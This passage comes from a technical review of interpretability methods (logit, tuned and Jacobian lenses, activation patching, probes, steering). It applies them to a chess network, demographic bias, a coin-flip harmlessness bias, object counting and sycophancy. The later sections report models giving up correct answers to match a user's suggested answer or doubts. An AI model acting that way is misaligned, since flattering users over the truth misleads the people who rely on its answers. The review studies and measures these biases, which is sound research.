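Patching between these two runs could test this. At about layer 45, where the lens favours "1" in both runs, a researcher could copy the stream at the last position from the judgement run into the recall run. If the model then answered "5", the copied stream must already have contained a signal that the lens did not show. If it still answered "1", the later layers probably get the difference directly from the earlier words.

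*Represented but Ignored* (2026) patched the answer position in models that process speech. In a Qwen model, patching at layer 26 shifted the output, but patching at layer 1 had almost no effect. The early patch is a useful control because it shows that swapping activations does not by itself change the answer. Like the early patches in the six-layer network, though, it does not rule out an early origin.

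Patching sometimes identifies no single layer responsible for a late change. In *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026), the lens showed correct and incorrect runs separating in the late layers. In the largest models, the wrong token became about 11.5 times as probable as the right one. But patching one layer at a time from the correct run into the incorrect one identified no layer or group of layers that restored the right token. The paper leaves open whether the cause is spread over many layers or whether the patches missed it.

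### Winning moves that the last layer rejects

Chess offers stronger evidence of late replacement. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied Leela Chess Zero, a chess program with a 15-layer transformer that treats each square of the board as a token. The network gives every legal move a probability. To read its preferred move after a given layer, they adapted the logit lens by zeroing what the later layers would add and keeping those layers' normalisation steps.

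In a chess tournament between these readings, the one taken after the first layer had an Elo rating of 609. The rating rose to 1670 for the reading after the second-to-last layer and 2268 for the full network.

On many puzzles, however, an intermediate layer ranked the winning first move highest and the full network did not. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these *forgotten puzzles*. The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of them, and the network chose a quiet move instead in 68.3%.

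With so many layers, one of them might rank the right move first by luck. Earlier research had found an attention head that helps the network look ahead by carrying information from the destination of the third move to that of the first. Sandmann and colleagues cut this connection in 2,068 forgotten puzzles that showed signs of look-ahead and in which the second-to-last layer still favoured the right move. The move lost first place in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% when they cut the head's other 4,095 connections. Many of the correct readings therefore depended on looking ahead.

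In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the right move still ranked first after the last layer's attention, but not after the final MLP. Reading out the move before the final MLP is equivalent to zeroing that MLP, because no other component remains. Without it, the network would have played the right move in these puzzles.

The last layer is still useful overall. Its attention and MLP together add about 600 Elo points, so the full network would score roughly 97% against the version without them. The final MLP may shift the network toward safe play, which works well in most games but fails when the winning move is a sacrifice.

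To test for such a preference, Sandmann and colleagues calculated how much the moves favoured at each layer would change a property of the position, such as the safety of the king:

Δc_l = Σ π_l(m) [c(after m) − c(before m)],

where c measures the property and π_l(m) is the probability that layer l gives to move m. A move with a probability of 0.7 that raises king safety by 10 and one with a probability of 0.3 that lowers it by 20 give 7 − 6 = 1. The early and middle layers favoured attacking moves, and the late layers increasingly favoured safe ones.

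They then altered the activations at layer 13 (counting from 0), the second to last, to make the network give less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the altered network solved 519 that it had previously missed and failed 129 that it had previously solved, a much better result than with changes in random directions.

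The change may have succeeded partly by making the network more aggressive in general. It also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved, where there was no earlier solution to recover. Changes based on three of the four safety-related properties helped at every layer, so the success at layer 13 does not show where the preference for safety begins.

The rival account is that earlier layers signal danger and the final MLP acts on that signal. One of the examples in the study suggests that late replacement can draw on an earlier preference. The right move was a queen sacrifice, and the network chose a pawn move instead. The probabilities, in per cent, were:

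| Move | After layer 8 | After layer 11 | After layer 12 | After layer 13 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen sacrifice | 27.69 | 40.50 | 41.78 | 56.96 | 35.99 |
| Pawn move | 26.56 | 35.78 | 33.58 | 8.85 | 36.12 |

The pawn move was already a close second before layer 13 lowered its probability, and the last layer then raised it again. This is only one narrowly lost puzzle, and the last layer could have computed the move independently.

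A researcher could separate the accounts by replacing only the part of the final MLP's input that represents safety with its value from a similar position where the network plays the sacrifice. If the MLP then stopped rejecting the winning move, the signal that caused the rejection would have come from an earlier layer. If the MLP still rejected the move, even after wider changes to the earlier danger signals, a preference built into its own weights would be more likely.

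Sandmann and colleagues compare their result to the late override that Li and colleagues reported in sycophancy. But Chen and colleagues used patching and found an earlier signal in sycophancy. The chess study provides direct evidence that the final MLP is necessary for many of the wrong moves, though it does not rule out a similar signal from earlier layers.

### Activations that grow with depth

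Sandmann and colleagues also found that the MLP output becomes much larger in the last layer of the chess network, and they point to similar growth in language models. If activations are larger in late layers, ranking layers by the size of their response could place a bias there even when the late layers are no more sensitive to it than earlier ones.

Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026), in *Fairness Pruning*, used such a ranking to look for demographic bias in three language models with up to 3 billion parameters. They compared prompts that differ in one attribute, such as "Christian" or "Muslim" in a sentence about a job applicant. Each neuron's score was

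BiasScore = average over the pairs of |μ(a₁) − μ(a₂)|,

where a₁ and a₂ are the neuron's coefficients on the two prompts and μ averages them over all tokens. They tested five demographic categories in English and Spanish. In all 30 combinations of model, language and category, the final layer had the highest average score.

The score does not correct for how large the coefficients usually are. In these models, a coefficient is the gate multiplied by the up-projection. Suppose that in a middle layer the up-projection is 1 and the gate changes from 1 to 1.2 between the two prompts, so the coefficient changes by 0.2. If the up-projection in the final layer is 4 and the gate changes from 4 to 4.1, the coefficient changes by 0.4. The final layer then scores twice as high, although its gate changed half as much.

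Martra and colleagues also scored the gate and the up-projection separately, and the highest scores often came in the middle of the network. The peak in the final layer could therefore come from growth in activation size, although the late layers might also combine the demographic information in a way that makes them actually more sensitive to it.

Dividing each neuron's score by its usual variation on unrelated prompts would help tell these apart. A control with harmless pairs, such as a red car and a blue car, would also help. If the final layer also scored highest for colours, its peak would not be specific to demographic bias.

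Correcting for size is not always appropriate, however. If an early layer writes 1 unit towards answer A and a late layer writes 5, the late layer contributes five times as much directly to the final logit difference. But these sizes don't show how much each layer affects the layers after it, because in most current language models each layer normalises the stream before using it. Adding 1 unit to a stream of length 10 can change the next layer's input more than adding 5 units to a stream of length 100. Uncorrected sizes are therefore better for finding the components that write an answer than for finding the earlier components that influence them.

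Zeroing the neurons gave mixed results. On BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, removing the highest-scoring religion neuron from Llama-3.2-1B changed the overall bias scores by at most 0.12 percentage points. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing the top 20 religion neurons lowered the religion score from 6.00% to 1.50% on ambiguous questions. On questions whose text gives the answer, the score fell from 3.84% to −1.67%, so the model's answers now leaned against the stereotype. In the 1B model, removing five neurons lowered the score on ambiguous questions from 5.33% to 3.67%, but removing 40 raised it to 6.67%.

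Martra and colleagues explain that their score ignores direction, so it selects both neurons that promote a stereotype and neurons that oppose it. The experiments show that the selected neurons can affect biased answers. To show that the final layer matters more than the others, they would also have to zero the same number of neurons in earlier layers.

Another measure gives nearly the opposite pattern. *It's How You Ask* (2026) patched 28 layers to study the effects of gender-associated language. Patching layers 0 to 7 changed the output most, with a KL divergence of about 6.4 to 6.6, which fell to 5.4 by layer 22. KL divergence counts any change in the output, whether or not it makes the answer more biased, and an early patch has more layers left to disturb. Measuring the logit difference between a stereotyped answer and a neutral one would show whether the early layers have a larger effect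 on the bias itself.

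## Predicting a coin flip: how the choice of lens changes the layer

A fair coin comes up heads half the time, regardless of what depends on the result. Many language models predict otherwise when one side would lead to a harmful request. Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, traced this bias through three models with the logit lens and concluded that it "accumulates late in the network". But Nguyen did not patch activations, so an earlier origin would also fit the results. A different lens might also have placed the onset at a different layer.

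### Four hundred coin flips

The test comes from earlier Anthropic research on Claude Sonnet 4.5. A user asks for one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip. Task A (if heads) might be to invent a card game that teaches multiplication, and Task B (if tails) to plan a terrorist attack on a landmark. The user flips the coin, and the prompt ends with "it came up". The model has to predict the user's next word, and nothing in the prompt makes heads more likely than tails.

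Nguyen combined 10 harmless tasks with 10 harmful ones. Each of the 100 pairs appears in four versions, which vary the task that comes first and the side of the coin that leads to the harmless task. This makes 400 items. If p_H and p_T are the probabilities that the model gives to "heads" and "tails", then

q = p_H / (p_H + p_T)

is the share that goes to heads. The harmless outcome has probability q when heads leads to the harmless task and 1 − q when tails does. The bias is the average of P(harmless) − P(harmful) over all the items. It is 0 for a model that treats the coin as fair and 1 for a model that is certain of the harmless outcome.

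Other preferences average out to zero. For example, a model that gives heads a 60% probability on every item scores 0.2 on half of them and −0.2 on the rest. A preference for whichever task comes first cancels out in the same way.

Most base models had a bias close to zero. After post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, most models favored the harmless outcome. The bias was 0.078 in Llama 3.1 8B, which gave the harmless outcome 53.9% of the probability, and 0.662 in Qwen 2.5 14B, which gave it 83.1%. Gemma 3 4B slightly favored the other outcome. Larger models generally had larger biases.

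Because the design is balanced, a constant bonus for "heads" or "tails" in the last layers would cancel out, so it can't produce this bias. The model has to combine two facts from the prompt (which task is harmful and which side of the coin leads to it), and attention heads have to carry information about them to the last position.

### What the logit lens shows

Nguyen applied the lens to the last position at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Qwen 2.5 32B, and calculated the same bias from the lens's probabilities. The bias stays near zero through the first half of each network. In Llama, it begins to rise at about mid-depth and climbs unevenly. In both Qwen models, it stays flat until roughly the last quarter of the layers, then rises steeply, peaks in the last tenth and falls somewhat.

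Llama's earlier onset depends on counting very small differences. Its final bias is 0.078, so a researcher who required a margin of 0.1 might find no onset layer in Llama.

The lens can also show a preference that mostly disappears before the output. In the base version of OLMo 3.1 32B, the bias peaked at 0.31 about nine-tenths of the way through the network, and the final layers reduced it to 0.10. Training on example replies removed most of this internal bias. Later training to prefer better replies over worse ones brought it back, with a peak of about 0.60, and 0.40 remained at the output. A base model can therefore have a preference internally even when its answers show almost no bias.

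Nguyen also tested versions of the models with *adapters*, small sets of added weights that other researchers had trained on harmful advice in one narrow area. An adapter trained on dangerous sports advice reversed the bias in Llama, to −0.14, and its lens curve was nearly a mirror image of the original. In the two Qwen models, the curves with and without an adapter nearly matched until the final few layers. Those curves would look the same whether the adapters acted on the last layers or altered an earlier signal that only the last layers turned into a preference for "heads" or "tails".

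### Three accounts of a late rise

The late layers may themselves compute which side to favour, using information about the tasks and the coin that heads in the last part of the network bring to the last position. The lens would then show the bias roughly where the model computes it.

Alternatively, the last position may hold the preference much earlier, but in a form that can't be output directly, such as "the first task". The late layers would then only have to look up the matching side of the coin. Olmo seems to answer multiple-choice questions this way, selecting a position in the list several layers before it retrieves the letter.

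The model may also evaluate each task while processing its description. The words "(if tails)" come before the description of their task, so the model can already combine "harmful" with "tails" at the description's tokens. Attention heads at the last position would retrieve the result later, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku evaluates answer options while processing them and uses the results later. This account is compatible with either of the others because it concerns a different position.

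Patching could help separate them. Two of the four versions of each pair differ only in that the descriptions are swapped, which moves the harmless task from heads to tails. A researcher could patch the last position from one version into the other, layer by layer. A second experiment could leave the last position unpatched and change only the part of the stream that represents harm at the task descriptions, as Wong and colleagues did with correctness in multiple-choice questions.

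| Account | Patching the last position | Changing only the harm signal at the descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Late layers work out the preference | Favoured side changes only from about the layer where the lens curve rises | Little effect |
| Last position holds an earlier preference that is not output-ready | Favoured side changes well before the curve rises | Large or small, depending on where the judgement comes from |
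| Model judges the tasks while reading them | Early or late, depending on when heads fetch the judgement | Large effect until heads have fetched it, then little |

An early patch at the last position could still miss a signal that is the same in both versions. If the stream there contained only an instruction like "favour the harmless task", exchanging it would change nothing. Patching from a prompt with two harmless tasks might remove such a signal, if the presence of a harmful task triggers it.

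One result from Nguyen bears on where the judgement comes from. In a separate prompt, Nguyen asked six models which of the two tasks they would prefer to perform, and measured how strongly each model favoured the harmless one at the start of its reply. The models favoured it every time, and the pairs where they favoured it more strongly tended to produce a larger bias in the coin flip (r = 0.46 over all six models). When Nguyen averaged the results for each harmful task, the correlation was 0.62. However, each model saw only ten harmful tasks, and the correlation between these averages was not statistically significant in four of the six models.

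This correlation could arise because the model judges the tasks while reading them and uses that judgement in both prompts, or because late layers assess the tasks afresh each time. Both measures might also depend on how obviously harmful a task is. The correlation therefore suggests that the two preferences are related, but it gives little evidence about which layer either comes from.

### Errors in the logit lens

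Whichever account is right, the shape of the curves also depends on the lens. The logit lens is skewed towards some tokens. Belrose and colleagues also found that in BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction in more than half of the layers was often just the input token. In the coin-flip prompt, that would be the last token of "it came up". The lens might then give "heads" and "tails" almost no probability, but q would still compare them, because it is computed from those two probabilities alone.

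A skew towards "heads" would not create a false preference for harmless tasks, because the items are balanced. It could hide a real one, however. Suppose that the lens adds b to the logit of "heads" on every item, and that the model's actual preference adds d to the logit of the harmless side. The measured bias is then

σ(b + d) − σ(b − d), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x).

If d is 1 and there is no skew, the bias is 0.46. With a skew of b = 3, the same preference gives a bias of only 0.10, because the lens already assigns "heads" a probability close to 1, and changing the logit by 1 barely changes that probability. A flat curve in the early layers could therefore partly reflect this error. Averaging the harmless side's logit lead instead of the probabilities would avoid the problem, since b cancels and d remains.

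### A lens trained for each layer

The logit lens ignores what the later layers add on average, and it assumes that directions keep the same meaning at every layer. The *tuned lens*, which Belrose and colleagues developed, corrects for both with a matrix A_l and a vector b_l for each layer:

tuned lens at layer l = W_U · Norm(A_l h_l + b_l).

The matrix A_l converts the layer's directions into those of the final layer, and the vector b_l represents the average contribution of the remaining layers. Together they form an *affine map*, a matrix multiplication followed by the addition of a constant vector. Training leaves the model's weights unchanged and adjusts A_l and b_l until the lens's predictions match the model's final output as closely as possible on ordinary text.

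The choice of lens can change the onset layer considerably. On a passage from a research abstract, the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions in GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21, but the tuned lens did. Belrose and colleagues also found that a tuned lens trained on a base model works nearly as well on a version with further training. A researcher could therefore use the same tuned lens to read the coin-flip prediction in a base model and in its post-trained version, so that differences in fitting could not explain any difference between them.

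The main objection to a fitted map is that it can add something the layer lacks. In the six-layer network, 3 units of v reach the last position in layer 3 but become a lead of 2.4 for answer A only in layer 5. A tuned lens could learn that v leads to A and show the full 2.4 from layer 3 on. That reading would be reasonable because the later preference depends on v.

In a variant of this network, the MLP in layer 5 does not use v, and a head in layer 5 reads the cue token directly and writes the 2.4. The v at the last position no longer affects the answer, but it is still present exactly when the model prefers A. The tuned lens would learn the same translation as before and again show 2.4 from layer 3, two layers before anything at the last position contributes to the preference.

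Belrose and colleagues anticipate part of this concern by training the lens to match the model's output instead of the correct answers, so training doesn't push the lens to learn facts that the model lacks. That would not help in the altered network, where the lens matches the output perfectly and is still misleading. They also ablated the directions that most influenced the lens and found that these tended to have an unusually large influence on the model too. In the altered network, this causal test would expose the error, because removing v would change the lens's reading but not the model's answer.

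### A lens built from causal effects

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the *Jacobian lens* in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). It measures how the final layer changes when the stream at an earlier layer changes slightly, and it doesn't learn from the model's output. They object that the tuned lens relies on correlation and tends to "skip ahead" to the final answer when the model is still computing an intermediate step.

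A *Jacobian* is a matrix of derivatives. Here each entry gives the change in one number of the final stream for a small change in one number of the stream at layer l. Gurnee and colleagues averaged these matrices over 1,000 prompts and many token positions, including the effects on later positions:

J_l = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_l

Jacobian lens at layer l = W_U · Norm(J_l h_l).

If J_l were the identity matrix, this would be the logit lens. The averaging is meant to separate a direction's general effect on the model's output from its effect in a single prompt.

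The table compares the three lenses at the last position of the six-layer network. Each number is how much the cue changes the lens's reading of A minus B. The calculation leaves out normalisation and assumes that the tuned lens fits perfectly and that the average Jacobian equals the Jacobian for this prompt.

| After layer | Logit lens, both networks | Tuned lens, both networks | Jacobian lens, original network | Jacobian lens, altered network |
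|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

In the original network, each unit of v at the last position raises A's final lead by 0.8, so the Jacobian lens converts 3 units at layer 3 into a lead of 2.4. In the altered network, the same change in v has no effect on that lead, and the lens shows nothing until layer 5. The onset can therefore be at layer 3 or layer 5 of the same network, depending only on the lens.

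In real networks, however, the effect of a direction varies from prompt to prompt. For example, a signal that one task is harmful leads to the word "tails" only in prompts that connect the two. On average over ordinary text, the signal would more likely make the model say a word like "dangerous". A researcher who tracked only "heads" and "tails" through the Jacobian lens might therefore still see the bias appear only in late layers.

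Gurnee and colleagues describe a similar case in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They told it to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "orange" as the top word across a range of middle layers, and only the final layers switched to "edly", the next token. Tracking only the next token would have missed "orange". In roughly the first third of the network, the readings were mostly noise.

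Gurnee and colleagues also compared a base model with its post-trained version. After post-training, the lens showed reactions typical of the assistant, including safety concerns, while the model was still reading the user's message. This makes it more plausible that the models in the coin-flip study judge the tasks while reading them. However, Gurnee and colleagues studied a different model and did not test whether such reactions affect a prediction about a coin.

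### Telling a dog from a cat

In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) compared the two untrained readouts on images. They connected a vision encoder to GLM-5.2, a text-only language model with 743 billion parameters, by training a small network that converts each image patch into an input vector. They left the language model unchanged. They wanted to know whether the vectors already represent objects when they enter the language model, or the model has to work out what the objects are.

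For a picture of a dog on grass, the logit lens results suggested that the language model distinguishes the dog from the grass, because "dog" began to rank above "grass" on the dog patches only in the middle layers. With the Jacobian lens, "dog" ranked above "grass" on those patches from layer 12 of 78.

Either lens might be biased toward the word "dog", so Lee and colleagues ran a control with six pictures of dogs and six of cats. They calculated how often each lens ranked "dog" above "cat" on the dog patches, minus how often it did so on the cat patches. A lens that always ranks "dog" higher scores 1 − 1 = 0. The Jacobian lens distinguished the animals at every depth. The logit lens was unreliable before about layer 50, and until about layer 45 it tended to rank "dog" higher even on the cat patches. Its late onset therefore came partly from a bias toward "dog", which was absent from the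 model's actual answers.

A causal test also supported the Jacobian reading. Lee and colleagues added the Jacobian lens's direction for "cat" at the patches that showed a dog, and "cat" overtook "dog" in the model's answer in 22 to 24 of 24 trials. Adding the logit lens's direction for "cat" at the same strength produced this switch at most once. Most answers still gave the animal's original colour, so the change seems to have affected the category without destroying the rest of the image.

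In three smaller Qwen3 models, with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, however, the Jacobian lens separated dogs from cats only weakly, and the logit lens gave the stronger reading in the late layers. Adding the Jacobian directions changed at most one answer in 12, even though the models identified the animals correctly. Lee and colleagues warn against concluding that the lens works only in large models, because the Qwen3 models, besides being smaller, come from a different family and were trained differently with the vision adapter.

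A small independent test on GPT-2 also failed to reproduce the advantage. The logit lens ranked the model's next token higher than the Jacobian lens did at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium. The test averaged the Jacobian over at most 150 text sequences, compared with 1,000 prompts in the original study, but going from 30 sequences to 150 hardly changed the result. The logit lens also works fairly well on GPT-2, which leaves less for another lens to correct. So a researcher can't assume that the Jacobian lens will find an earlier onset, or that an earlier onset it does find is correct.

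### The tuned lens and a user's opinion

Research on sycophancy allows a rough comparison of the tuned lens, the logit lens and patching. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained tuned lenses for three models. One was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in which the logit lens shows the user's answer at about layer 17 and patching finds an effect from about layer 12. They measured the logit difference between the answer a model gives when the user states no opinion and the answer the user's opinion favours.

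With the tuned lens, the models showed little preference between the answers in the early layers and a strong one from the middle to late layers. Feng and colleagues compare this pattern to the stages that Wiegreffe and colleagues found in multiple-choice questions. They plot the curves without giving an exact onset layer, and their prompts differ from those in the earlier studies, so comparing the studies can't show whether the tuned lens moved the onset by a few layers.

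A trained correction might well miss the signal that patching detected. Chen and colleagues' probes could recover the user's favoured letter from the opinion heads, but those probes were trained on multiple-choice questions with opinions. Feng and colleagues trained their lenses on general text, so the lenses are unlikely to have learned how Llama represents a user's choice of B over C. Training a tuned lens on multiple-choice questions could produce an earlier onset in the same model, but it would also make the lens more likely to learn a correlation that the model doesn't use.

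## Counting objects in images: when decoding and causal effect come apart

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a small image classifier that counts objects and found that the information a probe (a trained readout) can decode is not always the information the model uses. In the middle layers, the tokens for the objects affect the answer, although a probe can barely decode the count from them. In the final layers, a probe decodes the count from the same tokens accurately, but changing them doesn't affect the answer. The classifier has no known bias, but many claims about where a bias is located are based on probe accuracy, so they could be wrong for the same reason.

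### The counting task

A *vision transformer* cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. It also has a *summary token* (usually called CLS) that doesn't correspond to any part of the image. The classifier computes its answer from the summary token, just as a language model computes its next-token prediction from the last position.

Huang and Chang took a 12-layer vision transformer that already classified photographs and trained it to count. Their images contained one to ten black shapes, either squares one patch in size or rectangles three patches long. They used 100 images for each count and split the 1,000 images into 750 for training and 250 for testing. The model reached 100% accuracy on both sets.

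The probing experiment used one random object token and one random background token from each image, along with the summary token. At each layer, a linear probe was trained on each kind of token to predict the count. Random guessing would score 10%.

For the patching, Huang and Chang used pairs of images. One image contained a square, A, and a rectangle, B, and the other was the same image without B. The model answered "2" for the first and "1" for the second. They moved activations from one run into the other, one layer at a time, and measured the logit difference between "2" and "1". They did this in both directions for the tokens at B's location, A's token and the summary token.

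| Layers | Probe on an object token | Probe on the summary token | Patching object tokens | Patching the summary token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Low accuracy | Low accuracy | Adding or removing B flips the answer | No flip |
| Middle | Weak but improving | Above 90% | Exchanging A's token flips the answer | No flip |
| Final | Above 90% | Above 90% | No flip | Flips the answer |

The early result is expected because moving B's tokens into the other run is much like drawing B into the image. The middle result is more surprising because A looks the same in both images, so its token can flip the count only if it contains information about the rest of the image.

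An object's activation does not pick up the exact total. In one test with four objects, Huang and Chang deleted everything except the rectangle, so the model answered 1. Patching in the rectangle's activation from the full image raised the answer to 2 at layers 6 to 8 (counting from 0) but left it at 1 at layers 9 to 11. Also patching in one of the missing squares gave 3 at layers 6 and 7, but patching in two squares with the rectangle never gave 4. The general pattern held in all 20 pairs of images they tried.

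The probe's task is also harder than the patching test's, which probably explains some of the mismatch. Suppose a middle-layer token encodes only whether the image contains at least one other object. A probe would get every one-object image right and guess among nine counts for the rest, so its accuracy would be 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 20%. The same information would be enough to separate 1 from 2 perfectly, which is all the patching test requires.

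The probes may also understate what the middle layers hold. Each was trained on 750 examples with 768 input values per example, so it could fit the training images using chance patterns that fail on new ones. But probes trained on the same number of examples succeeded in the final layers, so the count must at least be harder to decode from the middle layers.

### How attention could produce both results

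In a simplified example, an image has ten patches and each object covers one. Each object's token holds a 1 and each blank token holds a 0. A head at the summary token attends equally to all ten, so its output is 2/10 when there are two objects, and later components turn this into the answer "2". A probe on an object's token finds a 1 however many objects there are, so it can't predict the total. But changing one object's token to 0 in the two-object image lowers the head's output to 1/10 and changes the answer to "1". The information that determines the answer is spread over the ten patch tokens, so none of them contains the count by itself.

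In the real network, the object tokens can also attend to one another, which would explain why A's token contains some information about B by the middle layers. If heads at the summary token still read from A's token at that point, exchanging it changes the count. By the final layers, the object and background tokens all encode the count well, but the summary token apparently no longer reads from them.

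After the last layer, patching any token other than the summary token can have no effect, whatever that token contains, because the classifier uses only the summary token. The lack of effect at layers 9 and 10 is more informative, because later attention could still have used those other tokens.

The summary token shows the opposite pattern in the middle layers. A probe reads the count from it with over 90% accuracy, but patching it doesn't flip the answer. Huang and Chang suggest this is because attention is still writing new information into it. For example, if the middle layers contribute 1 to the lead of "2" over "1" and later heads add 6, a patch that changes the middle layers' contribution to −1 lowers the final lead from 7 to 5, and the answer stays "2". Alternatively, the early copy of the count might lie along a direction that later layers don't use. Repeating the patch while holding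 the later attention outputs fixed would help distinguish these explanations.

Huang and Chang call their account preliminary. They inferred it from the layers at which each method succeeds and did not intervene on attention. A direct test would stop the summary token from attending to object tokens in the middle layers and check whether the count fails.

### The same mismatches in a biased model

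If a prompt contains ten solved examples and eight have the answer A, a model may favour A on the next question. The cause would be the eight letters together. Each letter's token might hold only that letter, so a probe at any one of them could not distinguish an unbalanced prompt from a balanced one. A probe at the last position would also fail until attention heads had collected the letters there. A researcher who relied on the last-position probe would conclude that the bias starts at the layer where the letters are collected, although the model depends on the separate letters in earlier layers.

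Leftover copies cause the opposite error. In the six-layer network, a probe at the cue token succeeds up to layer 6, although nothing uses that token after layer 3. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports an example in small trained networks that predict closing brackets. A probe could decode a distance measure from the activations, but removing the directions it used reduced accuracy much less than removing the same number of random directions, at least for up to 32 directions. The networks evidently did not depend on the distance information to choose the bracket.

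Even when the model uses the information, a probe may do best at a later layer than the one where the information first arrives. Suppose heads in layers 10, 12 and 14 each copy a cue to the last position. Each copy adds 1 unit if the cue is present and 0 if it is absent, plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. After layer 10, a probe has an AUC of about 0.76, where 0.5 is chance. After layer 14, the three copies add up to a signal of 3 with a noise standard deviation of √3, so the AUC is about 0.89. If later layers then write unrelated information over the signal, the AUC peaks at layer 14, four layers after the cue begins to arrive.

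### Seven biases that peak past the halfway point

Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, measured such a peak for seven biases in language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters from five families. Each bias comes from a cue in the prompt. For three of them, the cue is a set of solved examples with wrong answers or a misleading pattern. For the other four, it is a user's suggested answer, an irrelevant fact or argument, or a fake earlier answer from the model itself.

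They used only questions that a model answered correctly without the cue. A question counted as *flipped* if the model switched to the cue's answer and *resisted* if it kept the right one. For each bias, they averaged the activations at the last position over the flipped questions and subtracted the average over the resisted ones:

d = μ(flipped) − μ(resisted), scaled to length 1.

How far a new activation lies along d then predicts whether the model will flip. To test this, Gupta and colleagues computed d from some datasets and applied it to another. The average AUC ranged from 0.69 to 0.82 across models. When they tested each layer separately, the AUC peaked 55% to 74% of the way through the network in all five model families. In a 32-layer model such as Llama-3.1-8B, that is roughly layers 18 to 24.

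In the patching experiments on the same Llama model, a user's opinion starts to affect the last position at about layer 12, and the model retrieves its answer from about layer 17. The two findings are compatible. Every prompt in the comparison contains the cue, and the two groups differ in the model's final answer, so d does not represent the cue itself. That difference should be easiest to decode around the layers where the answer forms. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only the final position and so captured the model's decision, not the whole computation leading to it.

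They also tested the directions causally, by subtracting a multiple of d from the stream at the last position:

h_l → h_l − α d_l, at every layer l,

where d_l is the part of d that belongs to layer l. Such an intervention, which adds or subtracts a chosen direction, is called *steering*. It corrected 7% to 20% of the flipped answers while keeping at least 90% of the resisted answers correct. Random directions of the same strength corrected under 5%. So the directions matter to the answer, and the effect is not just a general disturbance.

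The experiment doesn't confirm the depth, however, because it changed every layer at once. In the six-layer network, the difference between biased and unbiased runs at the last position is v after layers 3 and 4, with the A-minus-B direction added after layers 5 and 6. Subtracting the whole difference at every layer would remove the bias, but so would subtracting it after layer 3 alone or after layer 6 alone. Gupta and colleagues would have to steer one layer at a time, at comparable strength, to find out whether layers near the peak have more influence than earlier ones.

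Successful steering also does not show that a direction is specific to one bias. In Llama, at a higher strength, a bias's own direction corrected 29.2% of the flipped answers, compared with 21.9% on average for the direction of a different bias and 0.8% for a random direction. The directions for a user's suggestion and for a fake earlier answer were partly opposed, although both cues just name an answer. Different biases may share some of their later steps, or different directions may be able to push the model back towards the correct answer.

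Gupta and colleagues mainly asked when models acquire these biases. The base version of Llama flipped on 11 questions, while the version trained as an assistant flipped on about 5,950. The base versions of Gemma, Mistral and OLMo also rarely flipped, but Qwen's base version flipped more often than its assistant version. OLMo's flip rate rose from 5.3% to 57.7% after the first stage of assistant training, which used example replies.

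Some of this gap may be due to the prompts, which were identical for both versions and written for an assistant. Chen and colleagues had found opinion heads in Llama's base model by wording the claim without "I". Gupta and colleagues' results are partly consistent with this. They ran the base models on prompts where the assistant versions had flipped or resisted, and tried to tell the two groups apart with probes. The user's suggestion was the only cue that clearly improved the separation, raising the AUC by 0.17 over the same questions without the cue. Five of the other cues raised it by an average of 0.03.

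### Choosing attention heads by probe accuracy

*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* steers different kinds of component separately, which is a better test of location. It studies conversations in which a model gives a correct answer, the user doubts it and the model may retract it. Probes distinguished retractions from replies that kept the answer with 99.6% accuracy in the residual stream of Gemma-3-4B at layer 15, and with 97.3% accuracy in its MLPs at about layer 10. Only a few attention heads in the middle layers supported accurate probes.

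They then steered along the probes' directions in each kind of component. The table gives the percentage of initially correct answers that became wrong.

| Intervention | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7 | 51.7 |
| Attention heads, probe directions | 34.4 | 25.0 |
| Attention heads, random directions | 45.1 | 42.7 |
| MLP, probe direction | 43.9 | 44.4 |
| MLP, random direction | 42.6 | 44.7 |
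| Residual stream, probe direction | 41.2 | 44.2 |

In Gemma, the bias was most decodable in the residual stream, but steering there had no benefit. Steering the MLPs did no better than a random direction in either model. The probe directions clearly helped only in the heads, and even there, random directions produced about a third of the improvement in Llama (9.0 of 26.7 points). The benefit was smaller on other questions. On MMLU, steering Llama's heads lowered the rate from 63.9% to 58.8%, while instructing the model to stay truthful lowered it to 58.3%.

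The probes may be so accurate because they detect the wording of a retraction that has already begun. Retractions often contain phrases such as "My apologies". The attention analysis covers the tokens of the second reply, and if the probes also used activations from that reply, they could detect these phrases. The high accuracy already present in the early layers fits this explanation, although those layers might also pick up features of the question.

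The steering results suggest that attention heads are a useful place to intervene, but they don't show that probe accuracy is a good way to choose among them. To test that, the researchers would need to steer an equal number of heads with low probe accuracy. If those heads worked equally well, ranking heads by probe accuracy would have added nothing.

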